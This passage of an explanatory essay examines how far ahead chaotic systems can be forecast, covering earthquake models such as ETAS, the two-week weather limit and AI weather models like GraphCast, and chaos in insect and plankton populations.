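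Rules of thumb for how long a record must be differ enormously. One that Cecconi and colleagues quote requires $42^D$ readings for $D$ active variables, which is 130 million for five variables and 5.5 billion for six. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* gives a rule that requires only $10^{2+0.4D}$, or about 25,000 for six. Even this rule requires ten billion readings for 20 variables, which would take 27 million years to collect at one a day. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) puts the practical limit at five or six active variables.

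Even without chaos, a system can take a very long time to return to a similar state. A row of regular pendulums with unrelated frequencies takes just as long as a chaotic system. Thinking harder about a short record cannot supply past states that never occurred, though it may reveal laws that make them unnecessary. For this reason, weather forecasters gave up on analogues, or similar past states, and solve the equations of the atmosphere instead.

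A forecaster may also need to predict only the large, slow parts of a system. Cecconi's group simulated a system with about ten active variables whose slow part behaved as if it had three, so rough matches would be enough to predict that part. Similarly, the sea is full of small eddies that nobody could match, but the tidal water level has only three or four active variables.

The system's rules must also stay the same while the record accumulates. If engineers dredge a harbour, the old tide records describe how the tides behaved at its former depth. A system with more variables needs a longer record, which makes it more likely that the rules have changed since the record began.

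### Cost, disturbance and physics

Many states remain unknown only because measuring them costs too much. Instruments can measure the temperature of the deep ocean, for example, but nobody has put enough of them there. An advanced AI could help a great deal by designing cheaper sensors, working out where they would be most useful, and running the robots that install them.

Other states change when someone measures them. A warm thermometer heats a small drop of cold water, and a borehole drilled into a fault to measure water pressure alters that pressure. People may revise their beliefs and plans when asked about them. Smaller and gentler instruments reduce the disturbance but may not remove it.

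Physics also rules out some knowledge altogether. The uncertainty principle sets one limit, and the speed of light sets another, since nobody can know what a star four light years away is doing today. For large objects near the Earth, these limits matter far less than the quality of the instruments. Better engineering could therefore overcome much of the difficulty of measuring a system's state, although in a chaotic system extra precision lengthens a forecast only slowly.

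### Why nobody has predicted a major earthquake

An earthquake starts where the stress on a fault overcomes the friction that holds its two sides together. This usually happens kilometres underground, where nobody observes either quantity directly. *Earthquake energy dissipation in a fracture mechanics framework* lists the initial stress among the most difficult quantities to determine. Knowing the average stress across the fault would not be enough, because a rupture can start from one small patch even if the stress is well below the fault's strength almost everywhere else.

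AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that earthquakes are hard to predict because the inside of a fault is difficult to measure and because rocks break so much faster than the Earth's mantle moves. It argues that chaos in the mantle, whose slow movement loads the faults, is not the obstacle, since the mantle's Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years. If that is right, better instruments might improve earthquake prediction a lot.

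Researchers can estimate the stress on a fault indirectly. A team led by Liliane Burkhard of the University of Hawaiʻi simulated 1,000 years of large earthquakes in southern California and how each one shifted stress onto neighbouring stretches of fault. Day (2026) reports in *Chance of mega earthquake hitting California now at a 'historic high'* that the southern San Andreas and San Jacinto faults now carry more stress in this model than at any time in that period. The result does not show when the next large earthquake will happen, because nobody knows exactly how much stress the faults can bear.

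An earthquake prediction must give a time, a place and a magnitude. sisma's *Why Earthquakes Resist Prediction, and What Seismology Offers Instead* (2026) summarises the US Geological Survey's position that nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake by that definition. Seismologists instead offer probabilities over years or decades, short-term forecasts (mostly of aftershocks), and early warnings sent seconds after a rupture begins.

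The standard short-term model is called ETAS, for *epidemic-type aftershock sequence*. It treats earthquakes somewhat like infections, each of which can cause more. The expected number of earthquakes per day at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_j<t} A(m_j)\,g(t-t_j).$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate. Every past earthquake $j$ adds an amount $A$ that rises steeply with its magnitude $m_j$, and $g$ makes this contribution fade with time. In the model, magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The formula has no term for the stress on a fault. Agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted ETAS (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024, *EarthquakeNPP*).

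*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of such models. It compares 51,625 next-day forecasts, issued automatically by 27 models between 2007 and 2018, with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that occurred. One ETAS model forecast 678 earthquakes over 11 years, against 579 observed. About two-thirds of the models got the distribution of locations right.

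How well the models forecast the number of earthquakes depends on the test. Of the 21 models that covered magnitudes of 3.95 and above, only two passed a test that assumed earthquakes occur independently of one another. Twenty passed a test that allowed for clustering. The second test is more realistic but accepts a wider range of outcomes.

However, every forecast was too low on the days the large earthquakes struck, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, the largest of the period, and two others above magnitude 6. The models were much better at forecasting aftershocks. In the two weeks after most of the large earthquakes, over 80 per cent of the models gave daily numbers consistent with what happened. They did better because the main earthquake reveals something about the state of the fault that nobody could measure beforehand.

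### What machine learning has added

Stockman's group tested five neural networks on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, and none beat the simple ETAS formula, although neural networks might be expected to find patterns it misses. Earlier work had made such networks look better than they were. It used a Japanese dataset that left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier. It also tested networks on periods just before those they had trained on, so aftershocks in the training data could reveal the earthquakes that caused them.

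Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*. They fed a neural network the output of ETAS and a record of recent earthquakes, including many too small to be worth forecasting. This hybrid model was better than either ETAS or a neural network alone at forecasting the timing of earthquakes in a destructive sequence in central Italy in 2016 and 2017. It did not consistently improve forecasts of their magnitudes.

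Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions is harder still. In *EPBench* (2025), 90 per cent of the alarms from ETAS were false because it predicted a huge number of earthquakes. Neural networks raised fewer false alarms, but they did not catch a large share of the real earthquakes either.

Other researchers look for changes in the small earthquakes that come before a large one. Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026), in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*, had a program sort clusters of small earthquakes into categories without telling it what to look for. They applied it to the records before five large earthquakes:

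| Earthquake | Magnitude | Warning pattern the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Kahramanmaraş, Türkiye, 2023 | 7.8 | for about eight months |
| L'Aquila, Italy, 2009 | 6.1 | for about three months |
| Iquique, Chile, 2014 | 8.1 | for about two weeks |
| Amatrice, Italy, 2016 | 6.2 | none |
| Noto, Japan, 2024 | 7.5 | none, despite a swarm of small earthquakes that began in late 2020 |

The three successes are less impressive than they look, because the team chose earthquakes for which earlier studies had already found a build-up. The program still detected the change before all three when the team fitted it only to older data and moved forward in time. But five cases chosen after the event cannot show how often the program would raise a false alarm in a region where no large earthquake followed. Before Amatrice, the small earthquakes shifted to a different category, but they had also done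 so in previous years without a large earthquake.

Machine learning has done better in the laboratory. Karimpouli and colleagues note that it has predicted when some artificial faults would slip. Those faults were smooth and simple, and sensors surrounded them. This suggests that better measurements would help with real faults too, though they are also rougher and more complicated.

Some instruments are improving. Researchers in California have used a fibre-optic cable to detect earthquakes, and Phelan (2026), in *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate*, describes the technique as twice as precise as the current US warning system. However, it detects earthquakes that have already begun. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) makes a more ambitious attempt to track the stress on a fault through the ground's faint background vibration. It reports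 characteristic changes in this vibration before several large earthquakes, including the 2011 earthquake in Japan. But the researchers knew when each earthquake had happened, and the method has not yet been shown to predict one.

### Does a large earthquake start differently from a small one?

Seismologists disagree about how soon an earthquake's final size can be known, even once the rupture is in progress. *Nucleation and Cascade Features of Earthquake Mainshock Statistically Explored from Foreshock Seismicity* sets out the two main views. In the cascade model, every earthquake begins as a small slip and keeps growing as long as conditions allow, so a large one starts just like a small one. In the nucleation model, how a rupture begins partly determines how large it will become. In support of this view, Olson and Allen found that the frequencies in the first few seconds of shaking could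 be used to estimate the final magnitude.

Much of the later evidence favours the cascade model. *Hierarchical rupture growth evidenced by the initial seismic waveforms* (Okuda and Ide, 2018) found that earthquakes of various sizes that recur at the same place off eastern Japan grew in almost identical ways. Satoshi Ide then searched for pairs of large and small earthquakes elsewhere off Japan, and told the University of Tokyo that some pairs "start with exactly the same shaking characteristics". Ordinary seismometers record the slow movements of very large earthquakes poorly, so they might miss a difference in how large and small earthquakes begin. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* (Goldberg, Melgar and Bock, 2019) used better-suited measurements of 14 earthquakes around Japan and found that the strength of the first waves still did not reliably predict magnitude.

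Münchmeyer, Leser and Tilmann (2022), in *A probabilistic view on rupture predictability*, found that earthquakes of different sizes cannot be told apart until the rupture is half over, and that even then nobody can foresee whether it will reach another patch of fault and grow further. Chaos may be part of the reason. According to *The diversity of the physics of earthquakes*, small variations in stress and strength along the fault can change the course of most shallow ruptures.

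Whether large earthquakes begin differently from small ones is still an open question. *Earthquakes big and small* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect a difference. A slower start would suggest a larger initial patch, and therefore a larger fault and a higher chance of a large earthquake. This would only shift the probabilities, so identical starts in some pairs of large and small earthquakes do not rule it out. *Diffusional earthquakes and their slip-distance scaling* (2026) still calls it an unsettled hypothesis that large and small earthquakes begin similarly.

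Knowing an earthquake's final size from its first waves could add anywhere from a few seconds to a minute or more of warning, because the largest ruptures last several minutes. If the size becomes clear only halfway through the rupture, an alert can be either early and uncertain or late and accurate, as a researcher told Temblor for *Earthquake size is not foretold in the first second of rupture*. Greater intelligence would not remove that tradeoff if the first waves do not contain information about the final size.

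The fault may still contain information about how large an earthquake could be. *Critical slip distance on rough faults* (2026) proposes that a rupture starts on a tiny bump and has to break past larger and larger ones, so the fault's roughness helps determine where the rupture stops. Someone who could map those bumps beforehand might estimate how large an earthquake the fault could produce, but not the day it would begin.

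## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Meteorologists have two advantages over seismologists. They know the physical laws that govern the air, and satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the world every day. Even so, forecasts of the daily weather lose their value after a week or two. In a system like the three Lorenz equations, a forecaster can always predict further ahead by measuring the starting state more accurately, but in the atmosphere this may stop working beyond some point.

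Forecasters usually judge how far ahead their forecasts are useful from maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. These maps, for a level some 5.5 kilometres up, show the large highs and lows that steer the weather below. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, 0 means no skill, and by convention a forecast is useful down to 0.6. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the world's leading forecasting systems, reports that its main forecast typically falls to 0.6 after eight or nine days. The average of its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, reaches 0.6 after about ten days.

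### Why there may be a limit

In a 1972 talk, Edward Lorenz asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that the talk drew on a 1969 paper about fluids with eddies of many sizes. Lorenz proposed that the forecast horizon in such a fluid is finite and "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This is a stranger idea than the one people usually have in mind when they trace the butterfly effect to the Lorenz system, which he published in 1963.

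Small features of the air change faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double in about three days. Errors in a single cloud double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud sooner still. An error in the smallest eddies quickly makes the forecast of them worthless, then spreads to slightly larger eddies, where it takes a little longer to grow, and so on up to the storm system. If forecasters measure eddies one size smaller, they extend the forecast only by the time an error takes to spread from those eddies to the next size up, and that time gets shorter with each smaller size.

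Let $T$ be the time an error needs to spread through the largest eddies once it has spread through eddies half their size. In three-dimensional turbulence, the energy of the eddies falls with their wavenumber $k$ (which is inversely proportional to their size) as $k^{-5/3}$. It follows that the typical wind speed in an eddy of size $\ell$ is proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$. The eddy turns over in roughly the time that air takes to cross it:

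$$\tau \propto \frac{\ell}{\ell^{1/3}} = \ell^{2/3}.$$

If errors grow at the speed at which eddies turn over, halving the size multiplies the growth time by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. The total time for an error to climb from the tiniest eddies to the largest is then

$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \ldots) = \frac{T}{1-2^{-2/3}} \approx 2.7\,T.$$

The sum depends on the energy falling as $k^{-5/3}$. If it falls more steeply, as $k^{-3}$, an eddy's wind speed is proportional to its size, so eddies of every size turn over in the same time. Each halving then adds another $T$, and the sum $T+T+T+\ldots$ has no limit, as in ordinary chaotic systems such as the Lorenz system.

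| Size of the eddies where the error starts, compared with the largest | Horizon if small eddies change faster | Horizon if all eddies change equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.6 $T$ | 2 $T$ |
| 1/8 | 2.3 $T$ | 4 $T$ |
| about 1/1,000 | 2.7 $T$ | 11 $T$ |
| about 1/1,000,000 | 2.7 $T$ | 21 $T$ |

The atmosphere combines the two cases. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) puts the change from the steep spectrum to the shallower one at about 400 km. If the growth time is, say, two days for eddies of 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 km, an error that starts in the 400 km eddies takes ten days to reach the largest. Removing the errors from all smaller eddies too would add only 3.4 days. The finite limit therefore comes from the small eddies, and it exists only if their errors spread to the large ones.

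Lorenz's argument is more useful for explaining why a limit might exist than for locating it. For simplicity, Palmer assumes that the growth time halves at each step, which extends a seven-day horizon to 14 days. A ratio of 0.63 would extend it to 19 days. The limit is also not strictly absolute. Friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so at that size ordinary chaos takes over again and each tenfold improvement in precision lengthens the forecast, but only by seconds. Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved whether the equations of fluid flow themselves have a finite horizon.

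### From a thunderstorm to the whole globe

To find the limit, researchers run a weather model twice from almost identical starting states and treat one run as the real weather. Both runs use the same model, so model error doesn't cause the difference between them. Based on 2007 work by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, Selz and Craig describe three stages in which the runs drift apart.

The first stage happens in storms, where moist air rises and its water vapour condenses. The heat this releases quickly amplifies tiny differences, and within 6 to 12 hours the two runs have completely different clouds. In the second stage, the differences spread through air flowing out from the cloud tops and through gravity waves, which are ripples in the air. The winds then adjust until the effects of pressure differences and the Earth's rotation balance again. By the third stage, the differences have reached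 the highs and lows on the weather map and double about once a day. After roughly two weeks, even the largest weather patterns in the two runs are unrelated.

Errors in today's forecasts skip the first two stages because they start out large enough to grow directly in the highs and lows. According to Selz and Craig, the storms begin to dominate the error growth only when the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size. Until then, better measurements should lengthen forecasts at a steady rate, as in ordinary chaos. After that, the gains shrink towards zero.

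The idea of a two-week limit is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled in five days. They also point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms outside the tropics, a weakness that Lorenz later acknowledged. Models that include these processes put the limit slightly later. Vonich and Hakim cite estimates by Zhang and colleagues (2019) and by Falko Judt (2018 and 2020), which the table compares with Selz and Craig's own:

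| Estimate | Region | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | mid-latitudes | about 15 days, if today's starting error fell tenfold |
| Judt | mid-latitudes | about 17 days, when errors stop growing |
| Judt | tropics | more than 20 days, when errors stop growing |
| Selz and Craig | whole globe | 12 to 13 days, when error energy reaches a quarter of its maximum |

These figures differ partly because Selz and Craig measured the time until errors reach a quarter of their maximum, while Judt measured the time until errors stop growing. Errors reach the first point well before the second, so the two results do not contradict each other. Judt's model also simulated large storms directly. Doing this would have taken too much computing for Selz and Craig's 45-day runs, so their estimate comes from coarser grids of 20 to 80 km, with approximate formulas to represent the storms.

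Every estimate in the table comes from a model. Nobody can test the limit on the real atmosphere yet, because that would require an estimate of its starting state about ten times more accurate than any forecaster has.

### Weather models that learn from records

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of physics for each one. AI weather models learn from past weather instead. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the atmosphere over recent decades that ECMWF produces by data assimilation. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average error. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own output as its next input, as reservoir computers do.

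Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, has about 37 million weights, learned from weather data from 1979 to 2015, and forecasts in six-hour steps. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that such models, once trained, run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones.

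The accuracy of AI weather models surprised many meteorologists, who had given up on forecasting from past records. One estimate put the necessary record at $10^{30}$ years, but the AI models learn from about 40. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why such a short record can be enough. Unlike the method of analogues, a neural network learns a smooth rule that also covers states between the recorded ones. It can also apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

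ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model, AIFS, in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model at medium range. For rain, this gives an extra half day to a day of warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser too, at 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still describes the physics-based model as indispensable for fine detail.

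Google's models have made similar gains. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September Google DeepMind's hurricane model had predicted the year's storm tracks more accurately than any other public model and, for the second season running, had beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

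Most AI weather models start only from an assimilated estimate of the atmosphere, so errors in that estimate carry into their forecasts. Google's newest model, released in September 2026, also takes in the latest satellite readings, so it can start a new forecast every hour, according to *WeatherNext 3*. The paper reports the best medium-range skill so far, with especially large improvements for rain.

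### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

AI models have so far extended forecasts by about a day, which still leaves them well within the supposed two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used one of these models to challenge the limit by asking whether any starting state could have produced a good forecast much further ahead.

They began with ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at a particular moment in 2020 and ran GraphCast forward. They then compared the forecast with the weather that followed and calculated how a small change to each starting value would have changed the error. If $x$ is the starting state and $L$ is the total error of the forecast, each round of adjustment replaced $x$ with

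$$x - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the change. They repeated this many times for a two-day forecast, lengthened the forecast by three days, and repeated it again until it covered two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and the least successful case improved by 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they used arithmetic with more digits and extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and a statistically detectable signal lasted until day 33.

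The adjustments were small, typically a third of a degree in the temperature about 1.5 km up and 5 metres in the height of the 500-hectopascal level, which is about the same as the existing uncertainty in these values. Vonich and Hakim argued that if fast-growing small errors limited forecasts to two weeks, no starting state should produce a forecast that matches the real weather for a month. They suggested that errors in small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, which would make those patterns far more predictable than meteorologists have believed.

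Another possible explanation is that Vonich and Hakim's adjusted states make up for GraphCast's errors instead of coming closer to the true state of the atmosphere. A pinball player with a slightly faulty simulation of the table and a film of the ball's last twelve bounces could do something similar. A tiny change to the simulated start can correct almost any later bounce, so with enough patience the player could probably find a start that reproduces most of the film. But that start would make up for the faults in the simulation, and it need not be where the real ball began.

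They tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, and much of the improvement did not carry over. At four days, when Pangu-Weather benefited most, its error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. A few technical differences may explain part of the gap, such as Pangu-Weather starting from one moment and GraphCast from two moments six hours apart.

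The adjusted states had some physical plausibility. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to one day, which Vonich and Hakim could calculate only because they knew what the weather did next.

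*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, published by the same two researchers in November 2026, left the starting state unchanged and instead fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 dates. The correction had about 90,000 adjustable numbers, a quarter of one per cent of GraphCast's total, and again reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. A better starting state cannot explain this improvement, so the earlier 86 per cent reduction is weak evidence that the adjusted starting states were closer to the truth.

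Vonich and Hakim then adjusted the starting state and the model together, using Pangu-Weather as a check. They accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. The table shows how much the adjusted starting states alone reduced each model's error over ten days:

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 79% | 14% |
| With the check | 31% | 21% |

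Some improvement remained, so the adjustments probably correct real errors in the starting state, though this is uncertain because both models learned from ERA5 and may share its faults. In a last experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate model correction for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error further. They could not tell how much of this reduction came from real correction and how much from overfitting, and they wrote that this raises "uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

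### Do AI models have a butterfly effect?

GraphCast's ability to forecast 30 days ahead is evidence about the atmosphere's predictability only if errors grow in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested this for six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, NeuralGCM and GenCast. They ran each model from five starting states that differed by only a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty and compared the results with those from ICON, a conventional physics-based model.

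In ICON's most detailed version, with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew slowly from the start, apparently unaffected by the storms. The other four models showed some fast early growth, but it had little to do with rain and apparently came mostly from rounding errors on graphics chips. This fast early growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors.

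They then varied the starting error from its present size down to a thousandth of that. As the error shrank, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, a limit set by storms. The horizons of Pangu-Weather and Aurora kept lengthening at a steady rate, which would imply that better measurements could extend a weather forecast indefinitely. GraphCast's levelled off at 15 to 17 days, but only because of its numerical noise, which seems to come from the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic. This fits Vonich and Hakim's need for more digits to continue their adjustments beyond two weeks.

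All of these runs began on 26 June 2021, when there were strong storms over North America. Chen and colleagues also used that date to test four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. They concluded that these models, too, reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. However, in three of the four, errors at a scale of about 400 km were already as large as they could get when the forecast began. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM started with errors at that scale that were small enough to grow quickly, and they did not.

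AI models can still be sensitive to their starting states. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026) reports that small changes can alter Pangu-Weather's predicted track for Khanun, a typhoon that zigzagged across the western Pacific in 2023. Such sensitivity is enough for ordinary chaos, but a finite prediction horizon also requires smaller errors to grow faster than larger ones. Selz and Craig found no such growth in any AI model except as numerical noise.

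Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a good explanation for why the butterfly effect is missing from the models. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn only the average effect of those processes on the large weather patterns. The group tested this on a simplified system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose exact equations they knew. They trained 12 identical networks on different amounts of detail. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. A network trained on the full detail showed a burst of error growth much like the system's, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

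Pangu-Weather's four networks show the same trade-off. The network with 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but has no early burst, while the one with 1-hour steps has something like a burst but makes useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

These experiments weaken the case that the atmosphere is more predictable than previously thought. They show that a network can forecast a system well and still be far more predictable than that system. GraphCast may therefore be predictable 30 days ahead even if the atmosphere is not. However, ICON is also a model, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that disagreeing with a conventional model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. Vonich and Hakim's forecasts also matched real weather, although they already knew that weather when they made the adjustments.

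On the present evidence, most of the 30-day result probably comes from fitting the starting states to GraphCast's errors. Vonich and Hakim have suggested trying the adjusted states in physics-based models, and running them in one that simulates storms could test this explanation. If the forecasts still matched the weather after three weeks, meteorologists would have to reconsider the two-week limit.

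Even then, forecasters would need a way to find such a state without knowing the later weather, and nobody has one. Vonich and Hakim found that once errors in GraphCast start to grow, they double about once a day. At that rate, an error grows about a billionfold in 30 days. Forecasters would therefore have to know the starting state to within roughly a billionth of the error they could accept at the end, and no thermometer or satellite is nearly that accurate.

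### How much room is left

If the conventional estimates are right, forecasters have covered a little over half the distance to the limit. Craig and Selz, in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, compare the two on a single scale, counting a forecast as useful until the energy of its errors reaches half its maximum:

| | Horizon |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based forecasts | 7 days |
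| A perfect model with today's starting errors | 8.5 days |
| A perfect model with a tiny starting error | 13 days |

A perfect model would therefore add only a day or two, and Craig and Selz think AI models already provide much of that gain. ECMWF and Google report gains of up to a day, which is consistent with this. The other four or five days depend on knowing the atmosphere's starting state about ten times more accurately.

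Some of that accuracy could come from using existing measurements better. Craig and Selz calculate that an average forecast draws on only four or five days of observations, and they expect better data assimilation to provide most of the remaining improvement. Progress has been slow, though. ECMWF's forecasts gained 1.1 days between 2002 and 2018, about a quarter of it from better observations.

A superintelligence could probably improve forecasts much faster, with better instruments and better use of their readings. If it reached the limit, it would nearly double the horizon of today's physics-based forecasts, which is more than the marginal gain Amodei expects for chaotic systems in general. The extra six days would give people much more time to prepare for a heatwave. Beyond that limit, even a thousandfold improvement in the measurements would add very little.

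The two-week figure also applies only to large patterns such as highs and lows. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a limit of one to two days for rainfall at the scale of individual storms, and one to three days for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has already peaked. A forecaster who had reached the two-week limit might know that a deep low will cross a country in twelve days, but not which valley it will flood.

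## How far ahead ecosystems can be predicted

Ecologists have no equations as reliable as those for the atmosphere for most of the species they study, and they count animals far less often than weather stations measure temperature. An ecosystem forecast can therefore fail because the model is poor or the counts are too few, long before chaos limits it.

### Two islands of insects

In the 1970s the ecologist Robert May showed that a population can behave chaotically even if it follows one short equation. Suppose that a species of insect breeds once a year and then dies, and let $x$ be its number on an island as a share of the most the island could hold. Next year's share is

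$$x' = r\,x\,(1-x).$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the insects multiply when they have plenty of room, and the factor $1-x$ slows their growth as they crowd one another. If $r$ is 2, the population settles at half the maximum. If $r$ is 3.2, it alternates between a high level and a low one. If $r$ is 3.9, it fluctuates without ever repeating itself.

Take two islands with $r = 3.9$ and room for 1,000 insects each. One starts with 200 insects and the other with 201. On the first island $x$ is 0.2, so a year later it is $3.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.624$, or 624 insects. Repeating the calculation gives:

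| Year | First island | Second island |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 201 |
| 1 | 624 | 626 |
| 3 | 303 | 311 |
| 5 | 566 | 537 |
| 7 | 156 | 115 |
| 8 | 514 | 397 |
| 10 | 98 | 243 |
| 11 | 345 | 717 |

The gap narrows in some years, but over the long run it grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.5. Unlike air temperature, the number of insects can in principle be known exactly, but even an exact count would not keep the forecast accurate for long. The equation has no term for birds, so if a bird eats one extra insect in the first year, the effect on the forecast is the same as a miscount by one.

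Something similar happens in the laboratory. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* describes experiments on single-celled organisms, with each species grown alone and given a steady flow of food. Their numbers fluctuated irregularly in nearly every experiment. Two experiments gave positive Lyapunov exponents, a sign of chaos, but the records were too short to separate chaos from noise with certainty.

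### Plankton in a tank

The best controlled evidence from a whole food web comes from *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008). The experiment used a plastic cylinder, 74 cm high, filled with sediment and 90 litres of water from the Baltic Sea. The water held bacteria, several kinds of algae, and small animals that ate the algae or one another. The temperature stayed at about 20 °C and the lamps ran on a fixed schedule. Twice-weekly samples over 2,319 days gave 690 counts for each group of organisms.

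Although nothing outside the tank changed, the populations inside rose and fell by several powers of ten. The team trained a neural network on the record and used it to make forecasts at different lead times. Forecasts a few days ahead explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in most species. Forecasts 15 to 30 days ahead, or 5 to 15 plankton generations, had lost most of their accuracy.

Random disturbances could also make forecasts decay, so the team needed further evidence of chaos. The network outperformed the best linear model within a few time steps, which suggests that the fluctuations followed rules more complicated than a linear model with noise. The team also found moments when the tank had been in nearly the same state and measured how quickly its later states diverged, which gave Lyapunov exponents between 0.051 and 0.066 per day. Because noise can also push similar states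 apart, they recalculated the exponent from the fitted network without noise and got 0.04 per day, with a lower bound of 0.03. Telesh, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Chaos theory discloses triggers and drivers of plankton dynamics in stable environment*, later found signs of chaos in a year-long experiment with several such tanks.

These exponents correspond to a Lyapunov time of about 18 to 25 days, so the forecasts lasted only about one Lyapunov time. By the horizon formula, the effective starting error must already have been between a fifth and a half of the error that made the forecast useless. The horizon of 15 to 30 days is therefore a practical limit. If chaos were the only obstacle, a starting error ten times smaller would add 40 to 58 days and more than double the horizon.

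Better counts alone would probably not achieve this. *Probing the limits of predictability* (Massoud, Huisman and colleagues, 2018) fitted the same record with four equations for two predators and two kinds of prey, and used data assimilation to correct the model at each new count. Using every count cut the model's typical error by about three-quarters. But the error the model added between counts was two to nearly three times as large as the counting error. Without these corrections, the model's forecasts for every group except the copepods (tiny crustaceans) failed sooner than a forecast of no change.

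The crude equations gave both predators the same feeding and death rates and left out nutrients and the rest of the food web. A more intelligent modeller could probably do better with the existing record, and only then would more precise counting help much. Counting more often also has diminishing returns. The most efficient version of the model needed a correction only about every 17 days, close to the prediction horizon the earlier team found.

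### Chaos in wild populations

For decades most ecologists believed that chaos was rare outside the laboratory. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that earlier studies found it in only about 10 per cent of the populations studied, and that chaos theory had gone out of fashion by the mid-1990s. The largest survey after that found chaos in one of 634 series.

Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, found signs of chaos in more than 30 per cent of 172 population records. Earlier estimates were lower, and they attribute most of the difference to models that tried to predict a population from its own latest count alone. Suppose that a field has 100 voles this year. The vole population will grow if weasels are scarce and crash if weasels are common. A model that uses only the latest vole count can't distinguish the two cases, so it treats the difference in outcomes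 as noise. When Rogers and her colleagues limited their own method to the latest count, the share of records classified as chaotic fell from 34 per cent to just under 10.

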